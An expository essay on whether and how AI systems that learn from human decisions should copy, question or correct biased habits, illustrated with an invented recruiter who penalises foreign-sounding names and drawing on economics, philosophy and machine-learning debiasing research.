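The researchers had 662 American users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 in their feeds. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked about 1.2 places higher. The researchers found no such gap in friend suggestions for the 436 users whose suggestions they checked. They also studied 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Equally wanted posts by friends of the user's own religion ranked 1.1 places higher in News Feed.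 Friend suggestions again showed no clear gap, though this smaller sample could have missed one of up to 0.8 places.

The audits can't isolate haste as the cause because the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not see how either works. The researchers also compared posts that users wanted to see equally, but suggested friends who were equally familiar to users, and a familiar person can still be unwelcome. Facebook promoting posts by relatives does not explain the gap, which remained among posts by people outside the family.

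Agan and colleagues call slow choices "preferences" for convenience and grant that nobody can know for certain what a person truly prefers. Kleinberg et al. note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had practice in a predictable setting. For example, an experienced recruiter may recognise a good engineer's résumé at a glance, and a firm that discarded all her quick decisions would lose that skill along with some of the prejudice.

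### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists have proposed a more general rule for deciding which choices to trust. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options in a choice from its "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or how the options are presented. These conditions may affect what a person chooses, but a planner acting for her treats them as irrelevant. Roughly, option *x* ranks above option *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If she chooses *x* in the morning and *y* in the evening, the planner can't rank them without a reason to disregard one of the choices.

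The main accepted reason to disregard a person's choice is that she misunderstood her options because her attention, memory or foresight failed. American visitors to Britain, for example, sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. A planner can't use that choice to infer what they want. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made in sound ones. Evidence that conditions were suspect can come from sources other than the choices, such as a test of what the person knew.

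On this rule, the recruiter's late rejections are suspect if she was too tired to read the second page, but not if she read everything and rejected the applicant to avoid the write-up, since she understood her options. The firm can still refuse to copy those rejections, but its reason would be the purpose of the job. The rule also needs adapting to a recruiter who makes random slips. She will sometimes give each answer to almost every sort of file, so the firm would have to compare how often she gives each answer instead of looking for choices she never makes.

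The name penalty is harder to classify. If the name is an ancillary condition, like the order of the files, shortlisting a résumé under one name and rejecting it under another is a conflict. If the name is part of what she is choosing, there is no conflict, because the two applicants are different options. Bernheim and Rangel say their method works however the planner makes this distinction, so it doesn't determine how the firm should classify the name.

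Asking the recruiter which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter. Suppose someone would choose an apple for next week's snack but a chocolate bar when the moment comes. If she has to decide now which choice should count, she is deciding a week ahead, just as she was when she chose the apple. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices is just another choice and has no special authority. Watson argues the same about desires about desires.

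### Whether a consistent self lies underneath

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the wider practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that economists who do this picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences would be consistent if the shell did not interfere. These economists do not explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

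One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner might be too, since a cake's position can affect how tempting it is without causing an error in reasoning.

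This objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel than to most, because they leave options unranked when the remaining choices still conflict. Other defenders of purified preferences have replied directly. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, divides the critique into three claims and questions each: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that this requires no inner agent.

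Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as a household paying more than it needs to for the same energy. The recruiter's error about the accredited degree is also this kind of mistake, because she has a fact wrong. But a penalty that comes from dislike may have no settled underlying value. If it is 0.8 on an ordinary day, 0.3 after she has read a good covering letter and 1.0 after an argument with a foreign colleague, the average of the three is not her true view.

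Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest a way to find out how settled a choice is. They write the error in a decision as

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^{*}(X)$$

where *D*(*X*) is what a person chooses in circumstances *X* and *D\**(*X*) is what she would choose after careful thought about all the information available at the time. Nobody can observe *D\**, but a choice close to it should be hard to shift. Their test is to give a small random sample of people further information and suggestions and see how many change their choices. The firm could show some recruiters how past employees with foreign-sounding names had performed, and compare their later decisions with those of other recruiters. If the penalty falls, it was not their considered view. If it stays the same, it may be considered, or they may just be stubborn.

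### Asking through a dialogue

Direct questions let people explain themselves. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), the language model GPT-3.5 interviewed people about how a machine should behave. Each participant commented on a few varied examples. The model guessed which features mattered to the participant and suggested others to consider, and the participant explained why each did or did not matter. The model then asked about the example on which its judgment was least certain. After the interview, a language model used the transcript to judge new cases on the participant's behalf.

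In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 cases, and the researchers measured how well several methods predicted those labels. The accuracy figures for the first study give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases.

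| Method | Respectful behaviour | Crash dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| The same kind of language model, without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second result was borderline (p = 0.05) with only nine people. The dialogue did best on respect, where participants disagreed so much that a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. On the crash dilemmas, where they agreed more, ordinary labelling worked better and took less time. The average dialogue lasted about 18 minutes, while 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes at the participants' usual pace.

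The study can't fully separate discovering a person's values from influencing them. At least five of the 21 participants in the first study reconsidered what respect meant because of the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection. They may be right, but participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If the system had persuaded someone to adopt a new definition, their labels would have reflected it, and the system would have scored well for predicting a view it had supplied.

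### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman ask people to compare values as well as state them. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should answer a difficult question and what someone would pay attention to in answering it well, then turns the reply into a short description of a value. Other participants read about a person who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. Each such judgement adds an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, and the arrows form a "moral graph". The values with the most support from these arrows guide the system.

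In a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion, 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out on top. In the recruiters' case, one recruiter might say she looks for people who will fit in, and another might say she looks for evidence that an applicant can learn the work. If most of their colleagues think it would be wiser to move from the first value to the second, the firm has evidence that they endorse that change. It still would not know whether they act on the second value, since people can recognise that a value is wiser when they read a description of it and go on rejecting applicants with the same names. A group that shares a prejudice could also agree that the prejudice is wise.

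### Training people to answer

A learner that misunderstands how people turn their values into answers will infer the wrong values, even when people are clear about what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the learner. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The researchers told everyone how many points each event was worth, so that all participants worked from the same values.

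Two sensible people could still disagree about which clip is better. If the vehicle collects coins but makes poor progress towards its destination in one clip, and takes the best route but collects fewer coins in another, a person who adds up the points within each clip prefers the first. A person who asks how far the driver fell short of the best possible decisions prefers the second.

The researchers trained ten people to use each of these rules and gave ten others no such training. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the untrained group (p < 0.01). A learner that assumed the rule about falling short of the best decisions also recovered a good reward function more often when people had been trained to use that rule. The reward functions learned from people trained to add up points were comparatively poor, even though those people followed their rule. When the researchers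 trained people in one game and tested them in another, only those trained to add up points still followed their rule significantly more closely than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that the other rule, which was harder, had tired participants out.

A firm could use this approach to make its recruiters' answers easier to interpret. "Would you shortlist this person?" mixes an applicant's likely performance with the recruiter's workload, while "How well would this person do the job after a year?" is only about performance. But if the firm trains recruiters to ignore names, their answers will reflect how well they follow the training and won't show that they never endorsed penalizing applicants for their names.

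### When answers mislead

People may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Agan and colleagues had to consider this because the Facebook users they studied showed almost no preference for their own race in their ratings. The users had not been told that the study concerned race, and when 50 of them were asked to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. To hide a bias, they would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group across dozens of posts. By contrast, a recruiter comparing two résumés that differ only in the name can easily guess what the firm is looking for.

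A recruiter's answers may differ from her ordinary decisions because she wants to please the interviewer or because she sincerely rejects her own habit. The firm can learn more by randomly varying whether recruiters answer anonymously. If the penalty is 0.7 in anonymous answers and 0.1 in signed ones, much of the apparent change of heart is for the interviewer's benefit. The firm should also vary whether it tells recruiters that a machine will learn from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed this sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system better norms. If telling recruiters about the machine makes them drop the penalty even in anonymous answers, that is better evidence that they don't endorse it.

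People also invent reasons without knowing it. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied it could have mattered. A recruiter may be just as sincere when she says she rejected an applicant because of a gap in his employment. The firm can check her explanation with a correspondence experiment in which every résumé has the same gap. If she mentions the gap in 40 of 100 files with foreign-sounding names and in 10 of 100 with familiar ones, the gap can't be the whole reason.

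An interviewer can also lead people to an answer, and a language model that suggests considerations can do so in thousands of conversations at once. To detect this, the firm could randomly vary what the model suggests. One group of recruiters might first hear that customers like familiar names, and another that names don't predict performance. If the two groups end up with different views of the penalty, the suggestions have shaped their answers. The firm should also ask for each recruiter's view before the dialogue and again some weeks later, because a view picked up from the model may fade.

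## Deciding what to do with endorsed prejudices and unclear cases

Suppose a recruiter meets every condition in the firm's standard and has seen that past employees with foreign-sounding names did as well as anyone else. Weeks after her interview, she still says in an anonymous answer that people with such names should face a higher bar, so she endorses the 0.8. If the firm wants to keep the penalty out of its screener anyway, it needs a reason that does not depend on her approval.

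### Preferences that do not count

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, built the good of society out of people's preferences. He thought that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what that person wants. Like other defenders of idealization, he counted only "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they were well informed and thought carefully. But he excluded some of these too, namely "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help her hurt someone else out of malice, though her other wishes still count.

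Without an exclusion of this kind, a prejudice can outweigh the harm it does if enough people share it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If every preference counts, a large enough majority can justify removing the minority. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by calling such cases fanciful, since no real bigots want anything that intensely. Chang replies that weak preferences are enough if many people hold them. Suppose an applicant loses 10 units of welfare by being rejected, and each employee gains 0.1 by not having to work with her. Then 101 employees outweigh her loss, and plenty of firms have that many.

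Harsanyi's list may not cover the recruiter, who may wish nobody ill and just want the jobs to go to people like herself. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences does cover her. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a personal preference is about what a person does or gets herself, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin wanted to ignore external preferences when distributing goods and opportunities, because including them counts some people twice. Suppose two applicants want a job equally, each with a weight of 1, and three recruiters want it to go to the one with the familiar name, each with a weight of 0.4. The applicant with the familiar name then has a total of 2.2 and the other has 1, although he wants the job no more than the other does.

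Michael Winger, a lawyer who wrote to the *New York Review of Books* about Dworkin's argument, objected that the case for welfare or any form of charity also depends on external preferences. A recruiter's wish that disadvantaged applicants get a fair hearing is an external preference too, so a firm that ignored all such preferences would lose that wish along with the prejudice. Winger preferred a blunter principle, that all discrimination based on race is wrong. The firm may have to adopt the same principle, since Harsanyi's test excludes too few preferences and Dworkin's excludes too many.

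Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes two ways a society can refuse a preference. An output filter blocks certain results, as legal rights usually do, while an input filter keeps certain preferences out of the calculation. The firm could apply an output filter by leaving the 0.8 in the reward function and adjusting the final shortlist, or an input filter by removing the 0.8 before the screener ranked anybody. Goodin favours input filters, partly because counting a degrading preference disrespects its targets even if it doesn't affect the result. The firm also has a practical reason to prefer an input filter, because an output filter on shortlists would do nothing if the firm later used the same reward function to choose whom to promote.

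Goodin looks for grounds within a person's own wants where he can. One is reciprocity, in which everyone agrees not to meddle in other people's lives if others don't meddle in theirs. The recruiter might agree to that if she imagined applying for work abroad, where her own name would sound foreign. If she rejects it, Goodin accepts that we may have to appeal to ideals she does not share.

The law sets an outer limit on what a learner may copy, so an American firm may not copy the name penalty even if every recruiter endorses it. But the law doesn't cover many doubtful habits, such as favouring graduates of one's own university, and it has sometimes required discrimination. A learner that took its values from Texas law in 1945 would have learned to reject Heman Sweatt, because the state reserved its university's law school for white students until the Supreme Court ordered the school to admit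 him in 1950. DeBell's essay in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* mentions the case.

### Whose endorsement counts

A firm that refuses to copy a preference someone endorses can be accused of imposing its own values. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, says that Harsanyi's theory becomes inconsistent, and potentially hostile to individual freedom, when it filters out decisions made rashly or in strong excitement. This worry is serious when a decision mainly affects the person who makes it. But the name penalty mainly affects applicants, and a screener that copies it imposes the recruiter's values on them.

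The firm still has to decide which preferences are antisocial, and Harsanyi put off giving a general theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests. Without one, a firm could call a recruiter's preference for union members malicious when its real objection is that they cost more to employ. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training a model on stated principles makes its values easier to audit and revise. The firm could likewise publish a list of the habits it refuses to copy, with its reasons. Recruiters and applicants could then dispute the firm's choices, though publishing them would not prove them right.

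The learner could also ask the people affected. Chang would let fairness override other people's preferences only to protect someone who is willing to invoke it, so that person must have a say. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems look for rules that the people affected would agree to, using shortcuts where a full negotiation would take too much effort. One shortcut is virtual bargaining, in which the system works out what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. This is a much smaller task than working out coherent extrapolated volition. Under the same proposal, a personal AI system could follow its user's preferences unless doing so would severely or permanently harm others.

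That limit alone might not stop the penalty, because losing one interview is rarely a severe harm, although losing one at every firm would be. Bargaining works better, because people who did not yet know their names would have no reason to agree to a name penalty. They might well agree to a two-page limit announced in advance, since anyone can comply with it and it gets files read sooner. Real applicants do know their names, and each has an interest in the rules that favour them, so the firm should consult people before they apply and include some it has rejected.

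### Learning a want without adopting it

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, thinks the question of whose values to put into a machine rests on a misunderstanding. He wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using a separate model for every individual, and to help people get it, rather than have designers put in a single set of values. He argues that a machine can study bad people without becoming bad, just as criminologists do not become criminals. His example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. Instead of learning to take bribes, the machine would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and would look for ways to help him that do not make others worse off.

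This answer applies only to a machine that treats what it learns as facts about somebody else. An imitation learner would copy the demonstrator and take the bribes too. Inverse reinforcement learning usually makes the machine adopt the inferred reward function as its own, but Russell notes that a robot watching him in the morning should learn that he wants coffee without wanting coffee itself.

If the recruiter marks down foreign names because she dreads awkward lunches, a machine of Russell's kind could find her a better way to get along with new colleagues. If she simply wants foreigners to do badly, there is no harmless want behind the penalty for it to satisfy. Russell describes such cases with a "caring factor". In his model, Alice's overall utility is her own well-being *w<sub>A</sub>* plus Bob's well-being *w<sub>B</sub>* multiplied by a factor *C<sub>AB</sub>*, and Bob's works the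 same way. A machine that maximises the sum of their utilities therefore maximises

$$(1 + C_{BA})\,w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\,w_B$$

If Alice is indifferent to Bob, *C<sub>AB</sub>* is 0 and her feelings don't change the weight given to his well-being. If she resents him and *C<sub>AB</sub>* is −0.5, his well-being counts for half as much. At −2, the machine would work to make him miserable. Harsanyi's exclusion replaces a negative factor with zero. Russell cautiously supports this as a place where designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". He therefore lets designers build in one value, though he wants machines to learn the rest.

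He also sees difficulties. Pride and envy have the same mathematical effect as sadism and are far more common. Someone who cares a lot about Bob but envies him may behave just like someone who cares about him a little and doesn't envy him, so a machine may not be able to remove the envy alone. Ignoring pride might also damage people's self-respect.

Russell's machines cannot serve everyone equally either. He imagines a household robot that leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in Somalia need it more, and concludes that nobody would buy one. A machine must give some priority to whoever pays for it. The firm's screener can therefore look for the applicants who would do the job best rather than those who most need work, but it should not act on a recruiter's wish to exclude a group.

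### Customs with no visible use

Some habits do little harm but seem to have no purpose, and a learner that drops them all may lose something. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules, where following the rule directly benefits someone else, from "silly rules", where it does not. Speed limits are important in this sense, and many dress codes are silly. A silly rule can still matter to the people who follow it.

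One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. The men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers found that the men carried 402 arrows on nine trips but used only nine of them, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that inferred the purpose of an arrow might drop the smoking and the dark feathers. It could then lose a useful technique, because smoking the wood may make the shaft harder and straighter. It would also break rules that the Awá enforce. One man makes unusually long arrows, at 2.3 metres, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

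Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to test whether silly rules could be good for a group. Each group had 100 members, who depended on bystanders to punish anyone who broke a rule. Under an important rule, a member gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not, so a member could expect to gain from staying in the group only if more than half of the members were punishers. Members did not know the share of punishers and had to learn it by watching. Nobody gained or lost directly under a silly rule, but it gave members another chance to see whether a bystander would punish.

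Silly rules kept groups together when 60% of members were punishers but no one was sure of this, provided that punishers lost little by signaling their willingness to punish. About three-quarters of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of interactions lasted 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members, who no longer gained from staying.

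Silly rules were a burden when members already knew how many punishers there were. If silly rules govern 90% of interactions, only one interaction in ten is important. A punisher who loses 0.02 by signalling in each interaction therefore loses 0.2 per important interaction, as much as a victim gains on average when 60% of members are punishers. Groups like this collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) found a related benefit among simulated agents that learned by trial and error.

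These results show how a pointless custom could help a group, but not that any particular custom does. The simulations also leave out the burden that rules place on the people who might break them, because those people are not members of the group. This omission matters in hiring, where most customs fall on applicants, who are also outsiders. Since any rule that imposes little burden gives members the same information, recruiters who need a shared custom could have one about how they write up their notes.

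A learner that ignores the distinction can make two mistakes, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It may expect a dress code to vary as little from place to place as a rule against dangerous driving. It may also treat every enforced rule as equally important, and relax them all equally when it cannot follow them all. A screener with too little time to apply every custom should drop the two-page limit before it stops checking a surgeon's licence.

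The firm could find out whether the two-page limit is a norm by seeing what happens to a recruiter who shortlists someone with a three-page résumé. The limit is a norm if her colleagues object, and probably just a habit if nobody notices. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from this kind of evidence. It uses 48 arbitrary rules, such as a rule to write more than 400 words, that a simulated community enforces but that are not in the model's instructions. An enforced norm can still be unacceptable, since recruiters could also tease a colleague for shortlisting too many foreigners.

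### Copy, ask or refuse

When the firm cannot tell what a habit is, it can weigh the costs of its possible mistakes. The following figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a habit is an endorsed norm with probability *p* and otherwise a prejudice. Refusing a norm costs 1, copying a prejudice costs 5, and asking costs 0.3 and reveals the truth. The expected costs are then

$$\text{copy: } 5(1-p) \qquad \text{refuse: } p \qquad \text{ask: } 0.3$$

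If *p* is 0.7, the expected loss is 1.5 from copying, 0.7 from refusing and 0.3 from asking, so the firm should ask. Refusing is better than copying even though the habit is probably a norm, because copying a prejudice is much worse than losing a norm. With these losses, the firm should refuse if *p* is below 0.3, copy if it is above 0.94, and ask in between. If it cannot ask, it should copy only when *p* is above five-sixths.

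| Case | Copy | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Ask |
| The habit is almost certainly a norm (*p* = 0.96) | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.3 | Copy |
| The habit is probably a prejudice (*p* = 0.2) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Copying it wrongly does little harm (0.5 instead of 5) | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Copy |
| Asking is expensive (0.9) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Refuse |
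| One answer in five is wrong | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.74 | Refuse |

The fourth case could be the two-page limit. In the last case, the firm acts on the answer it gets. Asking adds 0.3 to its loss. The firm makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, and each wrong choice adds 2.2 on average (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5).

Russell gives a similar argument for asking. In his example, a robot is considering a hotel whose value to its owner could be anything from −40 to +60. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. Explaining the plan and letting her cancel is worth 18, because she has a 40% chance of cancelling and a 60% chance of keeping a booking worth 30 on average. A robot should ask less often if her time is valuable or her answers are erratic. A self-driving car, for instance, should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the motorway.

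A recruiter who stands by her prejudice is unreliable in a more awkward way, because her mistakes all go in one direction. Suppose recruiters always defend genuine norms but also defend half of their prejudices. The firm will hear "yes, I stand by that" 85% of the time, and the habit will be a norm in 70 of those 85 cases, or about 82%. That is just below the five-sixths needed to justify copying the habit, so the firm should refuse it even after a yes. It should also refuse after a no, so it loses 0.3 by asking and its decision stays the same. It would do better to ask her what the habit shows about an applicant's work, since it can check that answer, or to ask somebody else.

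The losses assigned to each choice are partly value judgements. Applicants bear most of the harm from a copied prejudice, so a firm that counted only its own losses might put in 0.5 instead of 5 and copy the habit. Asking takes less effort per file when the habit is more common. If one conversation settles a habit that affects 10,000 files, the effort per file is almost nothing, and the firm should ask about nearly every common habit it has real doubts about.

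### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that decides for itself when to ask. It starts with many models of how the demonstrator might behave and updates their probabilities as it watches her. At each step it considers only the leading models. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to that action, and acts with that probability. Whatever probability is left over is its chance of handing the decision to the demonstrator:

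$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi \in \text{top}} \pi(a)$$

Suppose there are two leading models of the recruiter, one that ignores names and one that applies the 0.8 penalty. For a daytime applicant of quality 1 with a foreign-sounding name, they give shortlisting probabilities of 0.73 and 0.55, and rejection probabilities of 0.27 and 0.45. The imitator shortlists the applicant with probability 0.55, rejects her with probability 0.27, and asks the recruiter with the remaining probability of 0.18, which would be zero if the models agreed.

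In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator's chance of asking the demonstrator shrinks towards zero over time. With high probability, the true model of the demonstrator always stays among the leading models, and when it does, the imitator's behaviour converges on hers. They also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, even when mistakes are permanent and nobody can restart the task. Earlier theory covered only tasks that restart.

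The proofs assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The guaranteed limits are also very loose. If all the models in the toy example start out equally likely, the formula's limit on total asking (the sum of the cubed probabilities) is above 10<sup>50</sup>. The 487 questions are therefore much better evidence that the method can work without asking many questions.

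The guarantee protects against new faults, which are things the demonstrator would hardly ever do. For example, the imitator would be unlikely to start rejecting every applicant born on a Tuesday. But the recruiter rejects 45% of strong daytime applicants with foreign-sounding names, which is too often for the guarantee to prevent the imitator from doing the same. Asking her makes the copy more faithful, because she applies the penalty each time the imitator hands her such a file, and her answers count against the model that ignores names. Eventually the imitator shortlists these applicants at her rate of 0.55 and stops asking.

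The imitator also queries the recruiter least about her most consistent prejudices, because its models soon make the same predictions about them. The firm would therefore have to choose some questions by how much harm a habit could do, even where the recruiter's choices are perfectly predictable. It could also send the imitator's questions to rested reviewers who cannot see applicants' names. The reviewers would then be the demonstrators, and the guarantee would cover departures from their conduct instead of the recruiter's.

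## Correcting biased decisions in the training data and the inputs

Once the firm has decided not to copy the name penalty, it can send new files to reviewers who cannot see names. But it has to train the screener on old decisions by recruiters who could see them. It can correct those decisions or change the information the screener receives about each applicant. The simplest corrections require only a count of approvals in each group. Others require knowing the size of the bias or how it affected the decisions.

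### Weighting decisions until the groups match

Reweighting asks the least of the firm. As Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it, every decision stays as it is, but some count for more than others in training. For each combination of a group *s* and a decision *c*, the weight is

$$W(s,c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}$$

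The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and decision were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

Suppose 50 majority and 50 minority applicants apply, and recruiters approve 30 from the majority and 10 from the minority. If group made no difference, 20 of the 40 approvals would go to minority applicants, which is 20% of all applications. Only 10% of applications are minority approvals, so each minority approval gets a weight of 2.0.

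| Combination | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, approved | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Majority, rejected | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Minority, approved | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 20 |
| Minority, rejected | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 40%.

The method recovers fair decisions only if equal shares of the two groups deserved approval. The weights correct too little if the minority applicants were better qualified on average, and too much if they were worse qualified. The method also gives every rejected minority applicant a weight of 0.75, whether they narrowly missed out or had no chance, so it doesn't identify those the recruiters wrongly rejected.

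Kamiran and Calders want the most accurate system that approves both groups at the same rate. They do not claim that the groups are equally qualified, and they would use this system even where the recorded decisions were right. In one of their examples, a bank cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, so it uses ethnicity to guess. The guess might make the bank's predictions more accurate, but they consider it unacceptable and note that it is illegal.

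A second method, called massaging, changes the decisions themselves. A model ranks the applicants, and the firm then relabels the highest-ranked rejected minority applicants as approved and the lowest-ranked approved majority applicants as rejected. Ten changes of each kind would equalize the rates in the example. This concentrates the correction on borderline cases, but the ranking comes from a model trained on the biased decisions. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) instead trains several models and changes the labels that their predictions most strongly contradict, provided that the change narrows the gap between groups. In fraud data with added errors, it restored more of the original labels than other label-correction methods did. If recruiters all mark down the same names, however, the predictions of models that use names as an input will match the recruiters'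 decisions, so the method lets its user exclude the group and related inputs.

In a test on American census data, Kamiran and Calders trained a model to predict who had a high income. It predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Duplicating some borderline cases and dropping others reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Accuracy here is agreement with the original labels, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when those labels are biased. A screener that had dropped the name penalty entirely, for example, would often disagree with the recruiters, and each disagreement would count as an error.

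### Estimating the fair decision

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that fair but unobserved labels exist, and that the person who labelled the data came as close to them as her bias allowed. They also assume that the fair labels satisfy some fairness rule, such as equal approval rates. Under that rule, and with the usual statistical definition of closeness, the bias multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for everyone in a group.

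The invented recruiter fits this description exactly, because deducting 0.8 from an applicant's score multiplies the odds of shortlisting by about 0.45. The correction multiplies them back. For applicants in the marked-down group, the training weights are

$$w_{\text{approved}} = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{\text{rejected}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

where *λ* is the size of the penalty. For a *λ* of 0.8, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The recruiter shortlists 55% of daytime applicants of quality 1 with foreign-sounding names and rejects 45%. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.38 and 0.14, so approvals make up 73% of the weighted total, the same as for applicants with familiar names. Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumptions, training on the weighted biased labels is equivalent to training on the fair ones, apart from a shift in the mix of applicants.

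*λ* is usually unknown, so their algorithm finds it by training a model, measuring how far the model breaks the fairness rule, adjusting the weights and training again. The *λ* it finds is only as good as that rule. Suppose every applicant with a foreign-sounding name has a quality of 1.5, every other applicant has a quality of 1, and biased decisions take 0.8 off the first group's scores, leaving them at 0.7. If the rule requires equal approval rates, a *λ* of 0.3 satisfies it, but 0.5 of the penalty remains. A firm that had measured the penalty with a correspondence experiment could set *λ* to 0.8 instead.

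Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where they knew the true labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2. A model trained on these labels was right 88.18% of the time, and the correction raised this to 96.16%, compared with 97.85% for a model trained on the true labels. But they had supplied the true share of 2s, a tenth of the images, and a firm rarely knows what share of each group it should have approved.

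One test used data about American communities to predict which had high crime rates. Requiring the model to predict high crime at equal rates across communities of different racial make-up raised its error from 11.6% to 30.1%. That error was measured against the recorded labels, which may be biased, so we can't tell how much of the increase was a real loss of accuracy.

The reason for changing weights instead of labels is partly legal, since a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data. This objection applies to massaging, which changes labels.

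### Writing the bias down as rules

A more recent method, *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), replaces the general fairness rule with an explicit description of the bias, written as logical rules with probabilities attached. In one example, a lender turns away 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay. A neural network predicts who can repay, the rules convert its prediction into the decision the lender would have recorded, and training compares that decision with the real record. The network can then learn fair answers from biased records. After training, the lender uses the network's predictions without the rules.

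For the recruiter, the rule would be that she rejects a quarter of the strong daytime applicants with foreign-sounding names whom she would otherwise have shortlisted. The rate is higher for weaker applicants (38% for those of quality zero), so a single figure would be an approximation. In simulations, small errors in the rate did little harm.

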